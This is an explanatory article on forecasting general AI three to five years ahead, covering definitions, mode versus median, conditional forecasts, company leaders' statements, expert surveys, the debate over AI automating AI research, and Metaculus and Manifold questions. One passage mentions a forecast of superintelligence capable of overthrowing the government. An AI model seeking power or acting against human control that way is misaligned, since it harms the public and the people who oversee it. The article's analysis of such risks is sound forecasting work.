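# Forecasting AI capability three to five years ahead, and why its course is hard to predict in detail

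## What does it mean to forecast general AI three to five years ahead?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is an AI system that can do most or nearly all of the mental work that people do. For decades, people have tried to predict when it will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites earlier work on a small set of these predictions, which tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were made. Forecasts have since become shorter. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, thought in autumn 2024 that AGI might be as little as a decade away, and by January 2025 he was calling it "probably 3–5 years away". Other heads of AI companies have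 named dates as near or nearer.

The dates covered by "three to five years" depend on when the phrase is used. It meant 2028–2030 when Hassabis used it, but in December 2026 it means the end of 2029 to the end of 2031. The phrase also doesn't specify what is supposed to arrive or how likely the speaker thinks it is.

### How developers train and test a model

Most of these forecasts concern large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they give the network text from the internet with a piece missing, usually the next word. They compare its prediction with the real text and adjust the parameters so that the next prediction is more likely to be right. They repeat this over trillions of pieces of data.

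Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. More compute allows more parameters and more data, and each tenfold increase has so far brought a steady gain across many tests. According to 80,000 Hours, developers have increased training compute more than fourfold a year, while better algorithms have made each calculation about three times as effective each year. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly twelvefold annual growth in "effective compute", and many forecasts start from growth of this kind.

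Post-training is whatever developers do to the network after pretraining. In one common form, people judge which of the model's answers are most useful, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like those. In another, which took off in 2024, developers give the model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical puzzles, let it write out its reasoning, and reinforce the attempts that reach the right answer. Many observers thought progress was slowing that year because they were watching pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which includes both methods, then grew from a tiny fraction of training compute to more than half of it.

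Researchers measure what a model can do by scoring it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and outsiders can't, even with half an hour and access to Google. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than random guessing. In 2024, OpenAI added reasoning training to an existing model to make o1, which scored 70%, about the same as the doctorate holders. These scores measure performance on exam questions, so claiming that a model can do a scientist's job requires a further argument. Every forecast of general AI depends on some argument of this kind.

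### A family of targets

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, whose 2018 charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The principles that the company's head, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus less on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). As Sarma and colleagues point out, the charter's wording doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it "most" is. If manual labour counts as well as desk work, meeting the definition requires capable robots.

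Surveys of AI researchers tend to use another term, "high-level machine intelligence", but its definition varies. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom define it as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, which is about as demanding as OpenAI's definition. Katja Grace and colleagues used a much more demanding definition in their 2023 survey of thousands of researchers, the point at which unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Oxford researcher Toby Ord quotes that wording in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay on how to read such forecasts. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is phrased. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but when the researchers were asked about "full automation of labor" instead, the date was 2116.

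Other forecasters compare machines with the best people in each field. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as a system that equals or beats the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also forecasts a narrower and earlier step, the "automated coder", which its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it.

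"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, not by comparison with human workers. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

Some of these targets can be ordered by strictness. A system that matches the top expert at virtually every cognitive task can also do the cognitive work of a typical professional, so the expert target cannot be met before the typical-professional one, at least for desk work. Likewise, a target that requires "every task" is stricter than one that requires "most". Other pairs have no fixed order. A machine might outperform every expert at desk work but be unable to repair a sink, and it would then meet the AI Futures Project's target but not the one in the 2023 survey.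 Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system could qualify by speeding up research enough to transform the economy while still failing at many ordinary jobs.

Some people who use the looser definitions think that AGI has already arrived. Forethought's essay mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* that argued that the leading systems of the time should count as AGI. Ord uses a somewhat stricter definition but calls the matter debatable. Sites that collect and score forecasts need a definite answer, so they write their own checkable rules. Those on Metaculus, the largest of these sites, are easier to meet than many of the definitions above.

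### Existence, deployment and transformation

Two people can agree on a definition and still be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three of them.

A capability exists as soon as some system has it, most likely inside the company that built it. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's best internal model solved more than 100 open problems in mathematics before the company had released it to anyone. Deployment comes later, when people build the capability into widely used products and work routines. Transformation begins when productivity, employment or the balance of power between states measurably shifts.

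A RAND paper gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045". Both may be right, because computer scientists typically forecast when the technology will exist and economists typically forecast when it will transform the economy. A fifteen-year gap between the two would not be historically unusual. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after the first adoption.

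People disagree about whether AI will spread that slowly. Software reaches its users without anyone rebuilding a factory, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable system might also help to plan its own introduction. But in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord describes a delay that comparisons with electricity miss. He likens a newly built superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but would lack the relationships, trust and experience of odd situations that a senior post requires. Some of that experience takes calendar time to acquire. He guesses that the extra delay would be between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. The range is wide mostly because nobody has measured the delay, but it is hard to argue that there would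 be none.

The events can also overlap. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread. If he is right, superhuman systems will exist while many offices are still adopting human-level ones.

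Most claims of "three to five years" predict only that general AI will exist by then, so a normal-looking job market in year four would be weak evidence against them. Someone can also accept such a claim without believing that most office jobs will be gone by year five.

### Reading a date as a distribution

Careful forecasters spread their confidence over many years rather than settling on a single date, and the spread is usually lopsided. The table shows an invented example for a forecaster in December 2026.

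| Year | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | 14% | 29% |
| 2030 | 12% | 41% |
| 2031 | 9% | 50% |
| 2032 | 7% | 57% |
| 2033 | 5% | 62% |
| 2034–2037 | 13% | 75% |
| 2038–2046 | 10% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year of arrival, here 2029. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%, here the end of 2031. The median is later because the early probability has to fit into the few years between today and 2029, while the late probability can spread over decades. No single late year is likely enough to change the mode, but together the late years move the median well past it.

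This forecaster could say "three years", meaning the mode, or "five years", meaning the median, without changing their mind. They might say "three to five years" to cover both. A listener is likely to take that to mean that AGI will arrive between three and five years from now. On the invented numbers, the chance of that is 21% (2030 and 2031 together), and there is a 50% chance that it will take longer than five years.

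Published forecasts of general AI can span decades. Early in 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to reach the level of top experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. (The group has since moved its medians about a year and a half earlier.) Ord remarks in Forethought's essay that if Kokotajlo shortened this to "4 years", almost everyone would take it as "between 3 and 5 years". A policymaker who saw the whole curve might sum it up as "no idea", which Ord thinks understates what the forecast tells us but is still the better summary.

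Mixing up mode and median has already produced wrong headlines. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, when 2027 was their most likely year, or mode. After the group released a new model that December, *The Guardian* and several other newspapers compared the old mode with the new medians and reported that the forecast had slipped. It had slipped, but the correct comparison is between medians, and Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters complain about the coverage but admit that they had not displayed their old medians very prominently. Lifland also said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely, and that one could debate whether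 this meant the median or the mode.

A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* proposed a simple remedy: give the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile, as American colleges do for the test scores of the students they admit. In a forecast, these are the dates by which the forecaster sees a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arrival. For the invented forecaster, they are late 2029, the end of 2031 and the end of 2037. Giving three dates is clumsier than saying "three to five years", but much harder to misread.

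### What could happen and what will

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says a common mistake is to forecast what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen. Many published dates come with a condition that other people leave out when they repeat the date. 80,000 Hours' guide gives a very roughly 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years, "absent a major pause". Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, prefaced a similar forecast in January 2026 with "if the exponential continues".

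A forecast with such a condition is about what is technically feasible if nobody deliberately slows the work down. To turn it into a forecast of what will happen, one has to add the chance of a slowdown and its likely effect. Suppose that the table above assumes no slowdown, so that the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is 50%. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a serious slowdown, through regulation or a treaty, and that AGI would then have only a 15% chance of arriving by the same date. The overall chance is

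0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 43%,

and the median moves beyond 2031, although nothing about the technology has changed.

The conditions attached to forecasts exclude different things. "Absent a major pause" excludes a political decision to pause, but not a war over Taiwan, where one company makes all of the world's leading AI chips, or a financial crisis that cuts off investment. "If the exponential continues" excludes all of these and any technical obstacle, so a forecast with that condition is a much weaker claim about the actual future.

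A government weighing a pause needs the conditional forecast, because it has to know what would happen without one, while someone choosing a degree or building a power station needs the unconditional forecast. The conditional kind is harder to check afterwards. If governments halted development in 2029, nobody could score a forecast of what would have been feasible by 2031.

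## Who expects general AI within three to five years, and who does not?

Most of the shortest timelines for general AI come from the people building it, and most of the longest come from surveys of researchers and experienced forecasters. There are exceptions. A researcher at Google DeepMind expects full automation around 2040, although the head of that company expects AGI within three years. Some people with no AI product to sell also give dates as early as any company's.

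### What company leaders have said

In September 2024 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in an essay, *The Intelligence Age*, that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, which is a higher standard than AGI. Two thousand days from that essay is early 2030, and three thousand is the end of 2032. In January 2025 he said that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", but that statement gave no date. By July 2026 he was saying "We are, like, in the singularity now", according to 80,000 Hours. The singularity is the point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow.

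OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further when the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra itself qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Fried added that it remained to be seen whether Astra could do its most advanced tasks in the real world without critical errors. A launch-day briefing can't establish that a system meets the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter.

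Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", meaning roughly a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In October 2024 he wrote that it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In January 2025 he was "more confident than I've ever been" that powerful capabilities were two to three years away, or between January 2027 and January 2028. A year later he wrote that, if AI kept improving exponentially, it could not be "more than a few years" before it was better than people at essentially everything. "A few years" is vaguer than "two to three", so these statements don't show whether his date had moved.

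Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told *The Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years. He sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

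Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform, while "full AGI" can do everything human minds can, including inventing scientific theories. In a December 2025 interview, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On 25 November 2026, with 13 months left before 2028, he put the chance of minimal AGI before that year at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

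Legg therefore sounds more bullish than Hassabis, but what Hassabis calls AGI resembles Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and Legg's earlier estimate of the gap between minimal and full AGI still held, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, after Hassabis's window ends in October 2029.

### The dispute over AI that does AI research

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, would have said early in 2026 that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

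Progress in mathematics moved Patel most. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that models are automating proof and have shown very little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that this matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures gives them only a little of it. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe produces a better model, and it can find out by running an experiment. Current models are best at this kind of persistent work on well-defined problems.

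He also relies on evidence from inside the companies. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months working within Anthropic. It concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that Anthropic's use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

One reader replied that he used AI at work every day and wasn't seeing anything like this. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that he still doesn't think today's models could automate all white-collar work. He had spent a year and a half arguing that their weak ability to learn holds them back. He now forecasts that AI will automate AI research first, and that the resulting progress will fix this weakness. The first step is the weak point in the argument, because if good AI research depends on the same kind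 of learning as other jobs, the models will fall short there too.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the loop will run as far as Patel expects. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion published by Patel, Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project consider a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, companies have a fixed stock of chips and little new real-world data, but their AI systems find more efficient ways to use both. The improved systems then find further improvements, until roughly ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil thinks the available evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

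Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but for 2027 he already predicts AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Impressive progress that year would therefore fit both his forecast and Kokotajlo's. They disagree about whether advances in software can keep producing further advances when the supply of chips and data does not grow to match.

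Others share Erdil's doubts. In a guest post on Noah Smith's blog in September 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Smith writes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that he is increasingly sceptical that an intelligence explosion is the right thing for people worried about AI safety to argue about.

### What the surveys found

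In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals estimated when machines would beat people at every task. The median was 2047, but even this comparatively cautious group gave a 10% chance of machines reaching that very demanding target by 2027. They answered in the autumn, before the first reasoning models existed.

The survey's date for machines that can do every task was 2047, but its date for full automation of labour was 2116. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents did not have a settled view of the future, so it would be unwise to treat 2047 as precise to within a decade.

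A newer survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly questions AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI for this purpose as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

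- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one better than nine-tenths of their peers, in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The human standard is performance in 2025, so it doesn't rise if people get better at their jobs with AI's help. A footnote to the same article instead describes the target as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best performer is harder to beat than someone at the 90th percentile, so the two versions could easily produce different dates.

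Nobody is likely to test a system in every office occupation, so the institute instead asks LEAP's panellists for the probability that more than half of them will agree in a vote, before 2100, that AGI exists. This gives the question a definite answer even while people like Brockman and his critics disagree about whether AGI has arrived. But it also means panellists have to predict opinion as well as technology. If a system met both conditions in 2035 but the panel took three years to be convinced, the correct answer would be 2038.

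The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a majority would occur before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute's article sums this up as a median forecast that AGI will occur by 2050, which is easy to misread as a 50% chance by that year. The 50% applies only if AGI arrives this century at all. The overall chance is

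0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050.

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the overall median is around 2057. These figures are approximate because the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. They are accurate enough to show that the typical LEAP expert puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 well below 20%.

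LEAP has had trouble with questions like this before. In its first wave, in 2025, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030, then predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one panellist is certain 23% of colleagues will choose "rapid", and another sees a 23% chance that all of them will and otherwise none will. Both expect an average share of 23%, but the first sees no chance of "rapid" winning the vote. In December 2025 the institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario.

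Critics also complained that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. There was no slower option. A co-author of the report replied that panellists only had to pick the closest match, so "slow" covered every slower future as well. That is a fair defence, but it means we can infer little from a vote for "slow" about how much progress the voter expects. The AGI question in wave 8 avoids the mistake about vote shares, because it asks directly for the probability of a majority.

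### Has general AI always been a few years away?

People often respond to forecasts of general AI within a few years by saying that AI researchers have always made them. The favourite example is from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later denied having said it. Herbert Simon, another founder, made a better-documented failed forecast in 1965, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

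Simon's prediction of twenty years was more typical than Minsky's of three to eight. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and those that had already failed, which is a good reason to distrust expert intuition about AI dates. For most of the field's history the usual forecast was about two decades, so the record doesn't show that AGI has always been three to five years off. People are rarely held to predictions they made twenty years earlier, but Hassabis will probably still be giving interviews in 2029 and can be asked about his.

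In the surveys by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for when machines would beat people at every task was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The remaining wait fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, whereas it would have stayed the same if the predicted date had slipped by a year for every year that passed.

Hassabis's forecasts are less tidy. The table starts after his autumn 2024 estimate of as little as ten years.

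| When he spoke | What he said | Implied window | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3–5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 | January 2029 |
| June 2026 | 3–5 years | June 2029 to June 2031 | June 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2–3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 |

Over the 21 months between the first row and the last, the midpoint moved three months later, which is close to a fixed date. But between January 2025 and June 2026 it moved 17 months later in 17 months, as the critics would predict, and then it moved 14 months earlier in a single summer.

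Accounts of what he said in between also differ. The June statement comes from a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), which also reports that he said in April 2026 that AGI was very likely within five years. But 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, writes that he had long said at least five to ten years and moved to three to five only in early 2026. Kanchwala also mentions reports that Hassabis gave longer windows in early 2026, and says exactly how his forecast changed is disputed. His statements point to roughly 2028 to 2031, but they vary considerably.

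In 2009, Legg published a probability curve for AGI that peaked in the mid-2020s and had an expected value of about 2028, as Aigazine recounts. Seventeen years later, he still predicts about the same date. His 2009 forecast put AGI nineteen years ahead, a distance at which Armstrong and Sotala found many failed forecasts, so a forecast made that far ahead does not always get pushed back. However, Legg now distinguishes minimal from full AGI, and he expects only the minimal kind by 2028.

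### Do the company heads have a reason to exaggerate?

A company that has to raise tens of billions of dollars for chips and data centres benefits if investors believe that general AI is close, and the same belief helps it recruit. This is a good reason to discount its chief executive's forecasts, but it doesn't explain as well why the forecast dates have become earlier. Hassabis worked for the same company in autumn 2024, when he was still saying that general AI was ten years away.

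Defenders of the short forecasts also point to people outside the companies. Patel shortened his forecast, and so did the AI Futures Project, which had lengthened its own a year earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks these updates go in the right direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of language models on human feedback, gives a one in three chance that superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He recently joined OpenAI's board, so he isn't entirely an outsider, but he used the forecast to argue that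 the companies should pause their research on better algorithms until they can protect it from theft, rather than to promote their work.

These four people's views are not fully independent, though. Mowshowitz describes the November revisions as a response to METR's report on Anthropic, and complains that forecasters should have made many of them months before. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. Much of the data also comes from the companies, including Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February 2026. The outside forecasters show that people can expect general AI soon without having a financial stake in that forecast, but they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

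LEAP is a better check because its members come from many fields and most don't forecast AI for a living. Their views have also shifted, but only a little. In two waves nine months apart, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

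Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours guide, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Extending Hassabis's two to three years in the same proportion would give a range from late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody knows whether a correction that worked over months also works over years, but applying it is more useful than ignoring his forecast.

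### Comparing forecasts of the same thing

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Legg's 65% for minimal AGI and LEAP's median of 2050 don't conflict, since a system could handle the ordinary person's mental tasks in 2027 and still do worse than a 90th-percentile tax lawyer for years afterwards. Erdil's target, full automation, is more demanding still.

Patel and the LEAP experts really do disagree. Patel expects AI to equal the best experts in every field by 2030. LEAP's threshold is generally easier to meet, since AI need only beat the 90th percentile, but its typical expert sees just a 20% chance of that by 2039. LEAP also requires a commercial product, a reasonable price and a convinced panel, which might account for a few years of the difference but not all of it. Timing explains a bit more, because the LEAP experts answered in spring 2026, when Patel's own forecast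 was still most of a decade or longer, and before the autumn's results in mathematics.

The surveys are also hard to reconcile. Grace and colleagues asked about every task, including physical work, and got a median of 2047. LEAP left out physical work and asked two and a half years later, yet its median was 2050, even before allowing for the 20% chance that the target is never reached this century. LEAP's target is easier, so its date should have been earlier. The difference must come from who answered and how the question was put, which is a reason not to use either median to refute a company head who says 2029.

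Erdil's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are the most directly comparable, because both cover the same scenario over the same three years. Erdil's upper figure of 20% means odds of one to four, and Kokotajlo's lower figure of 50% means even odds. To move from the first figure to the second, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if a software-only singularity is coming as if it isn't. Starting from his lower figure of 10%, he would need evidence nine times as likely.

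## What were forecasting platforms and prediction markets signalling in 2024?

Forecasting platforms and prediction markets combine many people's estimates into a single public number, which journalists often quote as the expected date of AGI. At the end of 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by about 2030 or 2031. Soon afterwards, traders on Manifold, a market that uses play money, gave almost even odds of it before 2028. The Metaculus date has since slipped by about three years and then moved back, and as of December 2026 it is April 2030.

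### How the sites work

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a probability or, for a question about a date, a curve of probabilities over possible dates. Nobody buys or sells anything, so it isn't a market. When a question resolves, the site scores forecasters on how much probability they gave to the right answer. The scoring is meant to encourage people to keep their forecasts up to date. Metaculus combines the individual curves into a "community prediction" and publishes the dates by which it gives a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of the event happening.

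According to *AI timeline prediction markets*, a January 2024 overview by AI Impacts, Metaculus uses a model that weights each user's predictions differently and gives newer predictions more weight. As a rule of thumb, if a question has n forecasters, about √n new predictions are enough to change the result substantially. The general-AI question has about 1,900 forecasters, so about 44 people reacting to the same news can substantially change a forecast that appears to rest on 1,900 opinions. Without this weighting, forecasts that people entered in 2021 and forgot about would make the combined forecast slower to respond to news.

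In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and costs 30 cents, anyone who thinks the event has more than a 30% chance can expect to profit by buying it, and their buying pushes the price up. The price is therefore a rough estimate of the event's probability. Traders who are more confident can bet more, whereas Metaculus forecasters can't give their forecasts extra weight by staking something on them.

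Manifold's traders bet with mana, a virtual currency they can buy with real money but can't turn back into cash. For a time, Manifold also ran "sweepstakes" versions of selected markets, with a second currency that winners could withdraw. Any user can create a market and write its rules, so Manifold has many AGI markets that define AGI differently.

Kalshi is an American exchange that trades in dollars and files its rules with the federal regulator under the Commodity Exchange Act. Polymarket, its main rival, also uses real money. People who can lose money have a reason to think harder before they bet, but real-money exchanges need rules they can enforce. The best-known AGI contracts on both sites are bets on whether OpenAI will announce that it has built AGI, not on whether AGI exists.

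### The two Metaculus questions

Most of the Metaculus dates that people quote come from two questions. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It asks for a single software system that can do four things, all easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a former award for chatbots. In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. Metaculus expects the judges to be reasonably well informed and to try to catch the machine out.
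- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of sentences in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Score as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages. The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

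Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, set a harder target. This question also has four criteria, but only some people need to be able to meet them:

- Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the participants can send text, images and audio files, and the judges ask questions designed to expose the machine.
- Control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
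- Average at least 90% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in dozens of subjects.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, counting only one answer per problem.

Both questions require a "unified" system, which rules out four separate programs packaged together. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car.

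Metaculus's general-AI question once also required at least 75% in every MMLU subject. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a market that copies the question, still has this older wording. The condition was gone by February 2026, according to the copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. The change made the target easier, but probably only slightly, because the robot requirement was likely to be harder.

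The older version of the question can resolve in three ways. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, its developers can state confidently and credibly that it would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. The second route doesn't require anyone to build the car, but the developers would have to say that their system meets these particular criteria. Greg Brockman's remark in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI therefore wasn't enough.

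Neither question measures whether AI can do most people's jobs. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run a project for a month, or it could do every desk job in the country and fail because it can't handle small plastic parts. Definitions made up of several tests generally have this weakness, so the Metaculus dates are at best a rough guide to when AGI, as most company leaders use the term, will arrive.

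### The readings at the end of 2024

In December 2024, forecasters on the Metaculus general-AI question gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031. A copy of the page archived on 22 February 2025 shows a median of 4 April 2030, with quartiles of October 2026 and April 2038. The forecasters thus saw a 25% chance that general AI would arrive within about 20 months and the same chance that it would take more than 13 years.

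The closest surviving Metaculus forecasts for weakly general AI come from two undated copies. One, which an archive stored in late January 2025, gives a median date of 11 December 2026 from 1,554 forecasters. The other, from early March, gives 14 October 2026. They show roughly what people on the site thought around the turn of the year, but neither is certain to date from December.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives a still earlier date, January 2026, which was about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. This forecast predates 2024, since the Lifeboat Foundation reposted the article on 18 July 2023.

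In January 2024, AI Impacts knew of only two Manifold markets on the year in which human-level AI would arrive, and both had relatively few bettors. Later that year a user began posting a monthly poll that asked whether "weak AGI" already existed. The poll didn't define AGI, except to say that a weak system need not be able to manipulate the physical world. By mid-2024 a third of respondents said yes, and the trend pointed to a majority in February 2025. Metaculus forecasters were still giving weakly general AI only even odds of arriving by late 2026. The two groups didn't necessarily disagree about what AI could do, because poll respondents could use any definition they liked, while the Metaculus question required, among other things, a system that could play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

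Traders in another set of Manifold markets bet on whether AGI would arrive before each of the coming years. The markets defined AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human being can, and did not mention robots. In early 2025 they gave a 14% chance of AGI in 2025, 47% before 2028 and 57% before 2029, according to *Forecasting AGI*, a blog post that compared the sites. *Forecasting AGI* suggests that the lack of a robotics requirement might explain why Manifold's dates were earlier than those on Metaculus. The prices were unstable, though. By spring, the chance of AGI before 2028 had fallen to 34%, according to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2030?*

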